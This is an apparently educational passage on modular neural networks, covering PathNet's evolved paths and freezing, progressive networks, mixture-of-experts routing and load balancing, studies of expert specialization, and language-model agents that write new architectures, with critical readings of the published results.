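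Only codes are copied from winner to loser. The weights stay where they are in the shared network, and only gradient descent trains them. Module 8 in layer 1, which path A never used, keeps the weights it learned from B's 800 images, and a later mutation can bring it back into use. Paths A and B also share three modules (5, 4 and 3 in the successive layers), so B started with modules that A had just trained. A path's score therefore depends on when it is trained as well as on which modules it contains.

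The limit of three modules per layer is necessary because the score has no penalty for size. A wider path has more weights to adjust and can usually fit the task better. Fernando and colleagues explain that, without a limit, evolution would widen the path until it covered the whole network. Freezing that path would then leave nothing to train for the second task. The limit prevents this, but it also means people decide in advance how much of the network a task can use, regardless of how hard the task is.

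### From one task to the next

Once the first task has reached a target accuracy or used up its training time, PathNet prepares for the second:

1. It freezes the best path, so that training can no longer change the weights of those modules.
2. It resets every other module to random weights.
3. It adds an output layer for the new task and creates 64 new random codes.
4. It runs tournaments on the new task. A new path can include frozen modules and use their outputs, but only its other modules learn.

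Fernando and colleagues found that without the reset, PathNet did no better than fine-tuning (continuing to train the old network on the new task), even though the reset discards training that might have been useful. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for the reset. Neither explains the finding, but a plausible cause is that many modules outside the winning path have also trained on the first task, as parts of paths that lost. If they keep their weights, a new path starts out adapted to the old task, and training it amounts to fine-tuning. Resetting them to random weights avoids this, and the new path can still reuse whatever is useful in the frozen modules.

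### Catastrophic forgetting

Freezing is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a network learned on one task when it trains on another. If the rain network from the first section is retrained to predict frost, the frost examples contain no information about which weights the rain predictions depend on, so training overwrites those weights along with the rest. This can happen even if the network has room for both tasks.

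In PathNet, the output for the first task depends only on the frozen modules of its path and on its own output layer. If none of those weights change, the same input gives exactly the same output after any number of later tasks. This guarantee holds only if someone specifies the task, so that the network uses the right path and output layer. Freezing also prevents later improvement on the first task. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that frozen modules retain old abilities but cannot be revised later. If the first task's data contained errors, its path will go on reproducing them.

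A less rigid alternative is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks and slows learning on the important ones. New tasks can still change every weight, but the method doesn't guarantee that performance on earlier tasks will be preserved.

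Freezing also reduces the number of trainable modules. A digit task can freeze nine of the 30. If each new task chose only unfrozen modules, three tasks would freeze 27 and leave one trainable module per layer for the fourth. Reusing frozen modules slows this loss but can't reverse it. Meinert and colleagues describe the general trade-off between methods that reserve parts of a fixed network, which gradually exhaust it, and methods that add modules, which make the network grow with every task.

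### The version with 64 workers

For video games, Fernando and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They trained the network with A3C, an algorithm that runs many processes, called workers, at once. Each worker plays its own copy of the game and sends updates to one shared set of weights. Workers in ordinary A3C update all the weights, but each of PathNet's 64 workers has its own path and updates only the modules on it.

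The tournaments also run in parallel. Each worker plays ten episodes of the game, posts its total reward, and compares it with the scores of 20 randomly chosen workers. If the best of them scored higher, the worker copies that worker's path with mutations. Otherwise it keeps its own path and plays again. While a worker is testing a new path, its posted score is −1,000, so that no other worker copies the path before it has a real score.

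During the second game, the frozen path from the first game stays active alongside the evolving path, so the new modules always receive the frozen path's features. Each mutation also has a 20% chance of inserting a module from the old path. Reuse is therefore partly built in, whereas in the digit version it has to evolve. The game network usually had four layers of ten modules, with up to four modules per layer in a path, so two games could freeze eight of the ten modules in every layer.

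### Results on digits and small images

The digit experiments used pairs of binary classification tasks, such as telling 5 from 6, with heavy random noise added to the images. Fernando and colleagues counted the generations needed to reach 99.8% training accuracy on each task, then added the two counts. PathNet needed 167 generations on average. A network with one fixed path of the maximum width needed 195 when it learned each task from scratch, and 229 when it learned the second by fine-tuning.

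Fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch, so the old weights were a hindrance on these tasks. PathNet avoided that problem and saved 14% compared with training from scratch. But the total includes the first task, where there was nothing to transfer, and the fixed-path network did not evolve paths, so some of the saving could have come from evolution on either task. Training PathNet on the second task with no frozen modules would have been a better control for transfer. The experiment also measured only how fast the networks fitted their training data, not how well they classified new digits.

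The next experiment did compare PathNet with itself. It used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 20 modules per layer and up to five of them in a path. After 500 generations, PathNet reached these accuracies:

| Dataset | Learned first | Learned second |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.3% | 39.8% |

Learning another dataset first helped in both cases, although this comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned network. The accuracies are also very low. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that a fully connected network of this size is generally too weak for these images, so the result shows that a poor classifier learned faster early in training.

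### Results on Atari and Labyrinth

In the Atari experiments, a network first learned one of three games (Pong, River Raid or Seaquest) and then one of twelve others, which makes 36 pairs. Fernando and colleagues divided each method's average score during training on the second game by the average score of a fixed-path network learning that game from scratch. They call this ratio a speedup, although it compares scores rather than training times. PathNet's ratio averaged 1.33 across the pairs, and fine-tuning's averaged 1.16.

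A single pair has a large influence on both averages. After River Raid, PathNet's ratio on Robotank was 6.86, and fine-tuning also did unusually well there, with 4.75. In Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional games, PathNet's average over six pairs was 1.26 against 1.00 for fine-tuning, and again one PathNet result stood out, at 2.95. Removing the pair with the largest PathNet ratio from both methods changes the averages as follows:

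| | All pairs | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, PathNet | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Atari, fine-tuning | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Labyrinth, PathNet | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| Labyrinth, fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.98 |

PathNet's advantage on Atari becomes smaller but remains. It beat fine-tuning in 23 of the 36 pairs and tied in one, and its median ratio was 1.14, against 1.02 for fine-tuning. On Labyrinth, its advantage disappears without the 2.95 ratio, leaving it slightly worse than fine-tuning and worse than learning from scratch. That ratio came from a game in which the player can either collect small rewards or accept a penalty to reach a large one. A run that happens to find the large reward will score far above the others, and the published ratios come from the best run of each search.

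Comparing methods by their best runs also favours the method with more runs. In Atari, PathNet had 243 hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate and mutation rate) and the controls had 45. If all the runs came from the same bell curve, the best of 243 would on average be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 45 about 2.2. PathNet could therefore have come out ahead without being any better. One Labyrinth experiment avoids this problem because Fernando and colleagues compared averages over all 243 settings. On a game about collecting apples and avoiding lemons, PathNet was significantly better than the fixed-path network both when learning from scratch and when relearning the same game. This is good evidence that PathNet was less sensitive to its settings on that game, but the experiment did not test transfer between different games.

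Evolving paths can also help without any earlier task. In two of the three Labyrinth games, a PathNet with no previous training had ratios of 1.25 and 1.10. Of the four transfers to those two games, two had higher ratios than the PathNet trained from scratch and two had lower ones. In Atari, PathNet scored below the from-scratch control in 11 of the 36 pairs, and on Star Gunner its three ratios were 0.50, 0.29 and 0.25. The frozen features that preserve what was learned on the old game can still interfere with learning the new one.

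### Progressive neural networks

PathNet followed an earlier DeepMind design that prevents forgetting in a simpler way. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a complete new network, called a column, for every task. Earlier columns are frozen, and their layers feed into the new column through trainable sideways connections. In the third column, for example, the output of layer $i$ is:

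$$c_{3,i} = f\big(W_i\, c_{3,i-1} + U_{1,i}\, c_{1,i-1} + U_{2,i}\, c_{2,i-1}\big)$$

Here $c_{3,i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer in the same column, and $c_{1,i-1}$ and $c_{2,i-1}$ are the outputs of that layer in the two older columns. The weights $W$ belong to the column, and the weights $U$ to the sideways connections. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so training column 3 can't affect the output of columns 1 and 2. Training can also set the weights in $U$ close to zero, so that old features have little effect on the new column.

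PathNet evolves the choice of which old parts to reuse, whereas people fix the wiring of a progressive network in advance. The two also differ in size, because each new column in a progressive network needs connections to all earlier columns, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. If the sideways connections between two columns have as many weights as one column, ten tasks take 10 + 45 = 55 times the weights of one column, and twenty tasks take 20 + 190 = 210 times. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used a shrinking share of their capacity, which suggests that much of this growth is avoidable.

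They used the same three source games and twelve target games as the later PathNet experiments. Average scores during training, relative to a single column learning from scratch, were:

| | Atari mean | Atari median |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 133% | 110% |
| Two columns, the first with random frozen weights | 96% | 95% |
| Two columns | 132% | 112% |
| Three columns | 140% | 111% |
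| Four columns | 141% | 116% |

The column with random weights is a useful control that the PathNet experiments lack. It gives the network the same extra size but no knowledge of another game, and it brought no benefit in Atari, so the gain from a trained column must come from what the column had learned. Full fine-tuning did as well as two columns, though, and its 133% equals PathNet's average of 1.33. The networks and selection rules differed between the two papers, so we can't use these numbers to rank the methods. They do show that PathNet's lead over fine-tuning depended partly on how well its fine-tuned control performed.

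Rusu and colleagues also found, across 72 three-column networks, that transfer was best when the new column combined old visual features with new ones of its own. It was worst in networks that relied entirely on the old columns' visual layers. The researchers suggest that old features can be good enough for a mediocre strategy, so training settles on it early. The same thing could happen in PathNet, where the first game's path is always active during the second.

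Later designs reduced the growth in weights. CompoNet, from *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024), also freezes a module after each task and adds a new one. The new module receives only the actions that earlier modules output, not their internal layers. It forms a weighted mixture of these actions, then adjusts or overrides it with a small network of its own. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the method transferred more knowledge than the alternatives on robot-arm tasks and Atari games. But every old module still has to run at each step, and the method requires known task boundaries.

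### Sequences of eight and ten tasks

An independent test on longer sequences came from Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*. They trained several methods on eight image datasets in random order and repeated this ten times. They gave each method the same number of weights, 7.1 million, and tuned each one on a single task order. Their measure compares a method's accuracy $A$ on a task with the accuracy $A_J$ of a network that trained on all the tasks together, and with the accuracy $A_R$ of random guessing:

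$$\rho = \frac{A - A_R}{A_J - A_R} - 1$$

A value of 0 means that learning the tasks one after another gives the same accuracy as joint training, and −1 means that accuracy is no better than chance. PathNet averaged −0.17 after eight datasets. If joint training reached 90% and chance were 10%, that value would correspond to an accuracy of 76.4%. A second test divided CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 into ten tasks.

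| Method | After 2 datasets | After 8 datasets | After 10 CIFAR tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.20 | −0.66 | −0.30 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

Serrà and colleagues call this measure the forgetting ratio, but PathNet and progressive networks forget nothing, and their losses come from learning tasks less well in the first place. PathNet learned the first dataset almost perfectly, then struggled more with later ones as free capacity ran out. Progressive networks struggled with early tasks instead, because their columns had to be narrow to leave room for later ones within the same total size. On the ten CIFAR tasks, PathNet's average was even lower than that of plain training, which does nothing to protect old tasks.

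PathNet's results also varied a great deal between runs. After eight datasets, their standard deviation was 0.23, compared with 0.01 for progressive networks, so the order of the tasks or the random starting weights mattered a lot. PathNet took 4.5 hours to learn all eight datasets, compared with 1.4 hours for plain training. HAT was the researchers' own method, which is a reason for some caution about its lead, but not about the decline in PathNet's learning. HAT uses gradient descent to learn a nearly on-or-off gate for every unit. It can therefore give a hard task more units than an easy one, whereas PathNet needs a fixed module size and a fixed limit per layer.

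Another response is to add modules only when necessary. MNTDP, which *MoRe* (2026) lists among PathNet's relatives, keeps a library of modules and selects which to reuse and which to add for each task. The library grows more slowly when tasks have something in common, but unrelated tasks still need new modules. In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues reviewed such methods against ten requirements for an agent that learns throughout its life, including staying within fixed size limits and learning without an outside signal that the task has changed. They knew of no published test in which one agent met all ten.

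### Evidence on the choice of path

PathNet's distinctive claim is that evolution finds the right modules to reuse. Fernando and colleagues tested this on the digit tasks and found no correlation between the speedup and the overlap between old and new paths. In their view, PathNet was correctly using overlap where it helped and avoiding it where it didn't. But the correlation would also be absent if reuse contributed little to the speedup. Evolution also had little time to sort good paths from bad. Each generation trained two paths, so 167 generations gave 334 training turns over both tasks, or about five for each place in a population of 64.

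Martijho, a student at the University of Oslo, asked in the 2018 thesis notes *User:Martijho* whether searching for the first path was necessary. The notes in *Martijho-PathNet-Experiments* describe a test with a new implementation of PathNet. Some runs evolved a path for the first digit task, while others trained a random path for about as long. All runs then evolved a path for the second task. Over 600 runs, the two groups showed no significant difference in how many old modules the second path reused, and both reused fewer than random selection would have. With convolutional modules and five digits per task, evolving the first path led to somewhat more reuse, though PathNet still tended to train new modules. These are a student's working notes, and they measure reuse more than learning speed. They also suggest that easy tasks leave little reason to reuse modules, which would apply to the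 original digit experiment too.

A direct extension to a much larger network points the same way. Imai, Kawai and Nobuhara (2020), in *Stepwise PathNet*, started from InceptionV3, an image classifier with 95 layers of weights, already trained on ImageNet. For each layer, evolution chose between a frozen copy and a trainable one. Average test accuracies over ten runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were:

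| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PathNet tournament | 58.2% |
| Training from scratch | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 71.7% |
| Modified tournament | 74.0% |
| Modified tournament, with trainable layers starting from ImageNet weights | 79.0% |

The original tournament did worse than training from scratch. The modified one starts with a population of networks ranging from fully trainable to fully frozen, and it enters the latest winner in every new tournament. This concentrates training on fewer combinations. Starting the trainable layers from ImageNet weights added another five points, but on a dataset of food photographs the best version beat fine-tuning by only 0.2 points.

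The search ran only 30 tournaments, so it could test almost none of the about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible combinations. The layers selected for training also differed from the usual pattern of freezing early layers and training late ones. Imai and colleagues concluded that accuracy depended little on which layers evolution selected, perhaps because training the remaining weights can make up for small differences. The substantial gains over fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 are better evidence for combining frozen and trainable layers than for evolution's ability to pick the right ones.

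Other researchers have kept separate paths but replaced the evolutionary search. RPS-Net, by Khan, Shao and others, selects from random paths and encourages tasks to share weights, which requires less computation. It also trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs. In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer ranked it among the top methods for continual learning but considered it a combination of existing components. *Learning without Isolation* (2025) gave each task its own pathway through a single deep network, using the fact that only some of the network's channels are active at a time.

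## Modular networks that learn which parts to use

PathNet uses one path for a whole task, and somebody has to specify which task it is working on. This works for separate games or datasets but less well for language, because a single email can contain a date, a line of code and a sentence in French, with no labels to separate them. Many newer networks therefore use a router, trained along with the modules, to choose modules for each input. The modules are usually called "experts" and the whole arrangement a "mixture of experts".

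### Routing networks

*Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017) introduced an early design that can choose blocks by task, by input or by both. A router picks a block from a set, applies it and uses the result to pick the next, up to a fixed number of steps. It can also pass, which leaves the result unchanged. A choice between blocks has no gradient, so the router learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of +1 if the network classifies an image correctly and −1 if not. Ordinary gradient descent trains the blocks on the chosen route.

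In some versions each task had its own routing agent, and the simplest agent was a table of probabilities with one row per step and one column per block. This table ignores the image, so the agent learns a single path for its task, as in PathNet, but all the tasks train together. The agents share blocks that keep changing during training, which can make the agents' choices swing back and forth. Rosenbaum and colleagues therefore used a learning rule that damps these swings.

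"Routing Networks" divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and compared its system with cross-stitch networks, which give each task its own network and learn how much to mix the layers. Routing reached the same accuracy in 85% less training time. Its training time per task stayed nearly constant as the number of tasks grew, while that of cross-stitch networks rose in proportion. The system performed best when the extra reward for reusing blocks, meant to keep the network small, was zero or close to it.

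### One token through four experts

Language models usually route each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found a way to do this with gradient descent alone. Their layer has $n$ experts, each a small network, and outputs a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\, E_i(x), \qquad G(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{KeepTop}_k(H(x))\big)$$

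$$H(x)_i = (x W_g)_i + \varepsilon_i \cdot \text{softplus}\big((x W_{\text{noise}})_i\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $H(x)_i$ is that expert's score. The router computes the score with trainable weights $W_g$ and adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$. A second set of weights, $W_{\text{noise}}$, controls the size of the noise, and the softplus function keeps that size positive. KeepTop$_k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a share of zero.

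Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The numbers are invented:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before noise | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Noise | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Final score | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Share | 73.1% | 0 | 26.9% | 0 |

The noise has put expert 3 ahead of expert 2, so only experts 1 and 3 run. If they output 3 and −1, the layer outputs 0.731 × 3 − 0.269 × 1 = 1.92. The DARTS mixture also weights its options with a softmax, but it has to run all of them.

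If a slightly higher output would have reduced the error, the next update adjusts both active experts and raises expert 1's score relative to expert 3's. Experts 2 and 4 learn nothing from this token. With $k = 1$, the router wouldn't learn from the error either, because the softmax of a single remaining score is always 1.

### Total and active parameters

Adding experts makes a network larger but hardly changes the computation per token, because the number of active experts stays the same. Shazeer and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word. A model with 4,096 experts, four active for each word, had 24% lower perplexity than ordinary models using similar computation. On a larger collection of text, the gains continued up to 65,536 experts but shrank at 131,072.

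Current models use the same idea on a much larger scale. The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight language model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion (3.7%) are active for any one token. Of its 93 layers, 92 contain experts. Each of these has 896 routed experts, of which the router picks 16, and two shared experts that process every token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently, gives the dimensions of the experts. A routed expert has three weight matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million weights, and a shared one has twice as many. The totals are then approximately:

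| | Stored | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 49 billion |
| Shared experts | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Attention and everything else | 43 billion | 43 billion |

Routing saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. At four bits per weight, K3 takes about 1.4 terabytes. In its announcement, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI recommends running the model on at least 64 processors. Other large models activate a similar share of their parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

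### Module collapse

An expert that is slightly better than the others early in training, perhaps by luck, receives more tokens. It therefore gets more training, improves faster and receives still more tokens. The other experts stay close to their random starting weights and perform poorly, so the router keeps sending tokens elsewhere. This process is called module collapse, and in the extreme case the network contains hundreds of modules but uses only a few.

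Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect of this imbalance in a model with 256 experts, four of them active per word. Without any countermeasure, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, processing about 28% of all words instead of the 1.6% it would get from an even split. The model's perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 for versions that balanced the load. Imbalance also slows training, because experts run on different processors and the others have to wait for the busiest one.

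The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. Shazeer and colleagues add up each expert's shares over a batch, and call the total its importance. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{importance}} = w \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of importance}}{\text{mean importance}}\right)^2$$

For 100 tokens and four experts with importances of 70, 20, 10 and 0, the squared ratio is 1.16. If each expert had an importance of 25, it would be zero. Experts with equal importance can still receive different numbers of tokens, since one might receive many tokens with small shares and another a few tokens with large shares. A second penalty therefore evens out the estimated number of tokens per expert.

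The penalty favours even use of the experts whether or not an even split suits the data, and people have to choose its strength $w$. The choice hardly mattered in Shazeer and colleagues' tests, where strengths from 0.01 to 1 all gave perplexities of 35.6 or 35.7. With 896 experts, however, the penalty becomes very hard to tune, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. The amount of text over which the penalty measures balance may also matter. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that experts specialize more when training balances their use over the whole global batch. A likely reason is that a small batch may consist entirely of code, and balancing it would force code onto every expert.

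K3 instead adds a correction, or bias, to each expert's score when it picks the top 16, then leaves the bias out when it calculates their shares. Suppose a busy expert scores 0.60 with a bias of −0.05, and an idle one scores 0.52 with a bias of +0.05. The idle expert now ranks higher, at 0.57 to 0.55. The drawback is that this token goes to an expert the router rated lower. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, adjusts its biases in steps of a fixed size that somebody has to choose. K3 calculates its biases directly from the distribution of scores, which removes this setting.

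A blunter method is to guarantee every expert a minimum share of the tokens. Suppose 1,000 tokens each use two of four experts, and every expert must receive at least 400 tokens. If expert 4 is among the top two for only 50 tokens, another 350 must go to it instead of to an expert with a higher score. Every expert gets some training, but many tokens get worse processing. The damage is smaller if the rule applies only for a while. Shazeer and colleagues mention an earlier design that imposed a hard constraint only at the beginning of training.

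None of these remedies makes the experts different from one another. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that several modules in regular use may have learned the same thing, and that the usual checks for collapse don't detect this.

### Choosing modules by trial

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided collapse without a penalty. Their method is a form of expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating something hidden (here, the best modules for each example) and fitting the model to that estimate:

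1. Give every training example a random choice of modules and store it.
2. For a batch of examples, draw several alternative choices from the router and try them. Store the best one, or keep the old choice if nothing beats it. A good choice predicts the right answer and is also likely according to the router.
3. Make many gradient updates that train the modules on their assigned examples and train the router to predict the stored choices.
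4. Return to step 2.

The modules can still collapse if step 3 has too few updates. The method also needs extra computation because each alternative in step 2 has to run through the network.

Kirsch and colleagues tested it on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 0.9 million words. The table gives test perplexities after 50,000 training steps:

| Method and modules used at a time | 5 modules available | 15 modules available |
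|---|---|---|
| Expectation maximization, one | 236.8 | 229.7 |
| Expectation maximization, three | 236.3 | 246.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one | 240.5 | 240.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, three | 267.6 | 274.1 |
| Noisy top-k (Shazeer and colleagues' router), four | 338.3 | 422.6 |

A network with three fixed modules reached 241.3, so one well-chosen module did better with about a third of the module computation. Choosing three of 15 modules was harder to learn and gave a worse result than choosing one.

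Routers seem to need a lot of data, which would explain the noisy router's poor results despite its success for Shazeer and colleagues, who trained on between 829 million and 100 billion words. Kirsch and colleagues' modular network fitted the CIFAR-10 training photographs better than an ordinary network did, but it classified new images no better because the router had overfitted to specific features.

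### One network for many tasks

The systems so far have a fixed set of modules. Gesmundo and Dean (2022), in *muNet*, came closer to PathNet's aim of one large network that many people extend. They went back to evolution and one path per task, but their network grows. It starts from an image classifier that has already had general training. For each new task, the search copies a parent model and mutates it, giving each possible mutation a 10% chance. A mutation can do one of the following:

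- make a trainable copy of a layer;
- insert a small new layer between two existing ones;
- remove the top layer;
- change a setting such as the learning rate.

Layers without a trainable copy stay frozen, and the new model shares them with its parent. The best model for the task joins the system and never changes again, so later tasks can't cause forgetting.

Unlike PathNet's score, muNet's includes a penalty for size:

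$$\text{score} = q \cdot s^{P/P_0}$$

Here $q$ is the validation accuracy, $P_0$ is the number of parameters in the starting model, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much size matters. $P$ is the new model's parameter count, with each parameter counted as one divided by the number of tasks that use it. If $s = 0.3$, a new model as large as the starting one scores 30% of its accuracy when it shares nothing, and 74% when three other tasks use all of its layers, since $P/P_0$ is then a quarter.

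On ten varied image tasks, muNet averaged 2.39% higher accuracy than standard fine-tuning and used 47% fewer parameters per task. The search also tuned the settings for each task, so some of the gain may come from that tuning rather than from sharing layers.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DiPaCo*, applied paths to language models at Google DeepMind. The network has several levels with a few modules in each, and a path takes one module per level, so two levels of three modules give nine paths. Before training starts, the router assigns each document to one path based on the document's first 32 tokens. Each path therefore has its own share of the documents and can train on its own cluster of processors, far from the others. Every few hundred steps, clusters whose paths share a module average their changes to it. Partway through training, the router can also be retrained to choose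 the path that best predicts each document in a reserved sample, which approximates expectation maximization. After training, switching paths takes little computation, so the router can choose again about every 128 tokens.

With 256 paths of 150 million parameters each, DiPaCo matched an ordinary model of 1.3 billion parameters and took 45% less time to train. But it used 256 clusters, each with an eighth as many processors as the ordinary model used, for 32 times as many in total. If all of them ran throughout, training took about 18 times as many processor-hours. Douillard and colleagues assume a future in which computation is abundant and communication between distant processors is limited. Under today's conditions, the time saved does not seem worth the extra computation. All the paths also learned the same task, predicting web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding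 new tasks over time.

### Whether the modules specialize

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested this under controlled conditions in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). They generated data from a known set of rules, so the ideal division of labour was one module per rule. Networks with that division built in had a clear advantage, especially when there were many rules. Networks that learned the division missed most of this benefit, and both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Indicating to the router which information identified the rule reduced collapse but did not eliminate it. Choosing modules at random prevented collapse but produced poor specialization, so using modules equally often is not evidence that they have specialized.

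Nobody knows the ideal way to divide work among a language model's experts, so researchers look for experts whose work they can describe. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) first looked at single neurons within experts. In ordinary models, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, a single neuron in an expert usually detected a concept better than any single neuron in a comparable ordinary model. The gap was wider in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers took the best result across all experts in all layers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that means 6,144 candidates (48 layers of 128 experts), against one per layer in an ordinary model. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router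 had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

A language model then labeled hundreds of whole experts. The labels described narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), more often than broad subjects or particular words.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, examined three layers of the same Qwen model in more detail. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's output as a few active features out of about a million. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. For between 85% and 93% of features, one or two experts each supplied at least a fifth of the contribution. The 128 experts at layer 30 fell into eleven groups, the largest of which were computing (28 experts), text form, such as punctuation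 (21), and mathematics and reasoning (20). One expert dealt mainly with Java programming. Java was the subject of 86.7% of the sampled features that this expert dominated, compared with 1.9% of features from the other experts. An expert on arithmetic and polynomials was less distinct, with 59.1% of its features matching its theme, compared with 6.7% for the other experts. Another expert combined coding algorithms with exercise and health. GPT-5.5 wrote the descriptions, sorted them into groups and judged whether they matched a theme, so a mistake in a description could affect the percentages.

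Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, partly from the same model. They sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and listed the experts with the highest average router weights in each. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. The overall value for Qwen was 0.87. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 0.78, so most pairs of subjects had almost identical lists. Random lists of eight out of 128 would usually share one expert or none. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the shared group a "standing committee" and argue that balancing penalties may hold training back by working against this group.

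The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because they normally recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way in every subject. But the two findings are largely compatible, because an expert can have a narrow function that every subject uses, such as handling punctuation or sentence structure. Zhuo and colleagues assigned 36 of the 128 experts to text form, language, or names and identifiers. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that the committee handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts hold knowledge of particular subjects.

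### Modularity as an aid to understanding

If each module had one job that people could name, engineers could inspect it separately, trace a fault to it and replace it without retraining the rest. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* offers some support for this hope, citing work in which switching off selected experts reliably changed a model's behaviour. That is stronger evidence than a label, because it shows that the experts caused the behaviour. Zhuo and colleagues leave this test of their own labels to future work. Switching off their model's Java expert might impair more than its Java, or might have little effect because other experts can do the same job.

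The same review cites findings that functions arise from combinations of experts across layers, and an argument that sparse routing spreads knowledge even more widely. A list of named experts would not explain how they combine. In each of K3's expert layers, the router can choose 16 of 896 experts in about $7 \times 10^{33}$ ways. The list would also omit the 55 billion of K3's 104 billion active parameters that are outside the routed experts.

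## Language-model agents that write new architectures

The routers in the previous section choose among modules that people designed. A language-model agent can write a new module as code, train a network that contains it and use the result to decide what to write next. Karpathy's agent often changed training settings instead of writing new modules, but other projects ask agents specifically for new structures, mostly for language models.

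### The common loop

These systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. An agent reads the results of earlier experiments, often with notes on research papers, and proposes a change and a reason why it should help.
2. Another agent reviews the proposal, mainly to catch errors and repeats of old ideas.
3. An agent writes the code. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to an agent for repair.
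4. The system trains a small network that uses the new code.
5. It compares the trained network with a baseline.
6. It stores the code, the scores and a written explanation of the result.
7. It returns to step 1.

Regularized evolution has a similar cycle, but it mutates architectures at random, whereas an agent can choose a change based on what went wrong last time. The agent's explanation of a result may be wrong, since a design can score well for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. The prompts in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) therefore require each hypothesis to state what result would disprove it.

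### Code as a search space

A system that searches through code spends much of its effort on failed attempts, because most programs are not working networks, whereas every design in a cell space is. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their own system, ASI-Arch, and a general-purpose program-evolution system, OpenEvolve, 120 attempts each with the same language model. ASI-Arch produced a usable result in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. Repeated designs are also harder to detect in code, because two programs can look different and compute the same thing.

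People still limit the search, but by setting rules instead of listing the allowed operations. ASI-Arch's agents rewrite one type of layer. The new layer must accept and return data in the same form as the old one, its computation must grow more slowly than the square of the text's length, and it must not use later words to predict earlier ones. The network's width and number of layers stay fixed.

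Genesys, which Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, introduced, adds some structure to the code itself. It represents each block of a language model as a tree of smaller units, so an agent can rewrite one unit and leave the others intact. Cheng and colleagues report that this raised the share of successful designs by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting. The system trains many designs at 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. It produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, and the best outperformed comparable transformer and Mamba2 models on six of nine benchmarks. (Mamba2 is a recurrent design by human researchers.)

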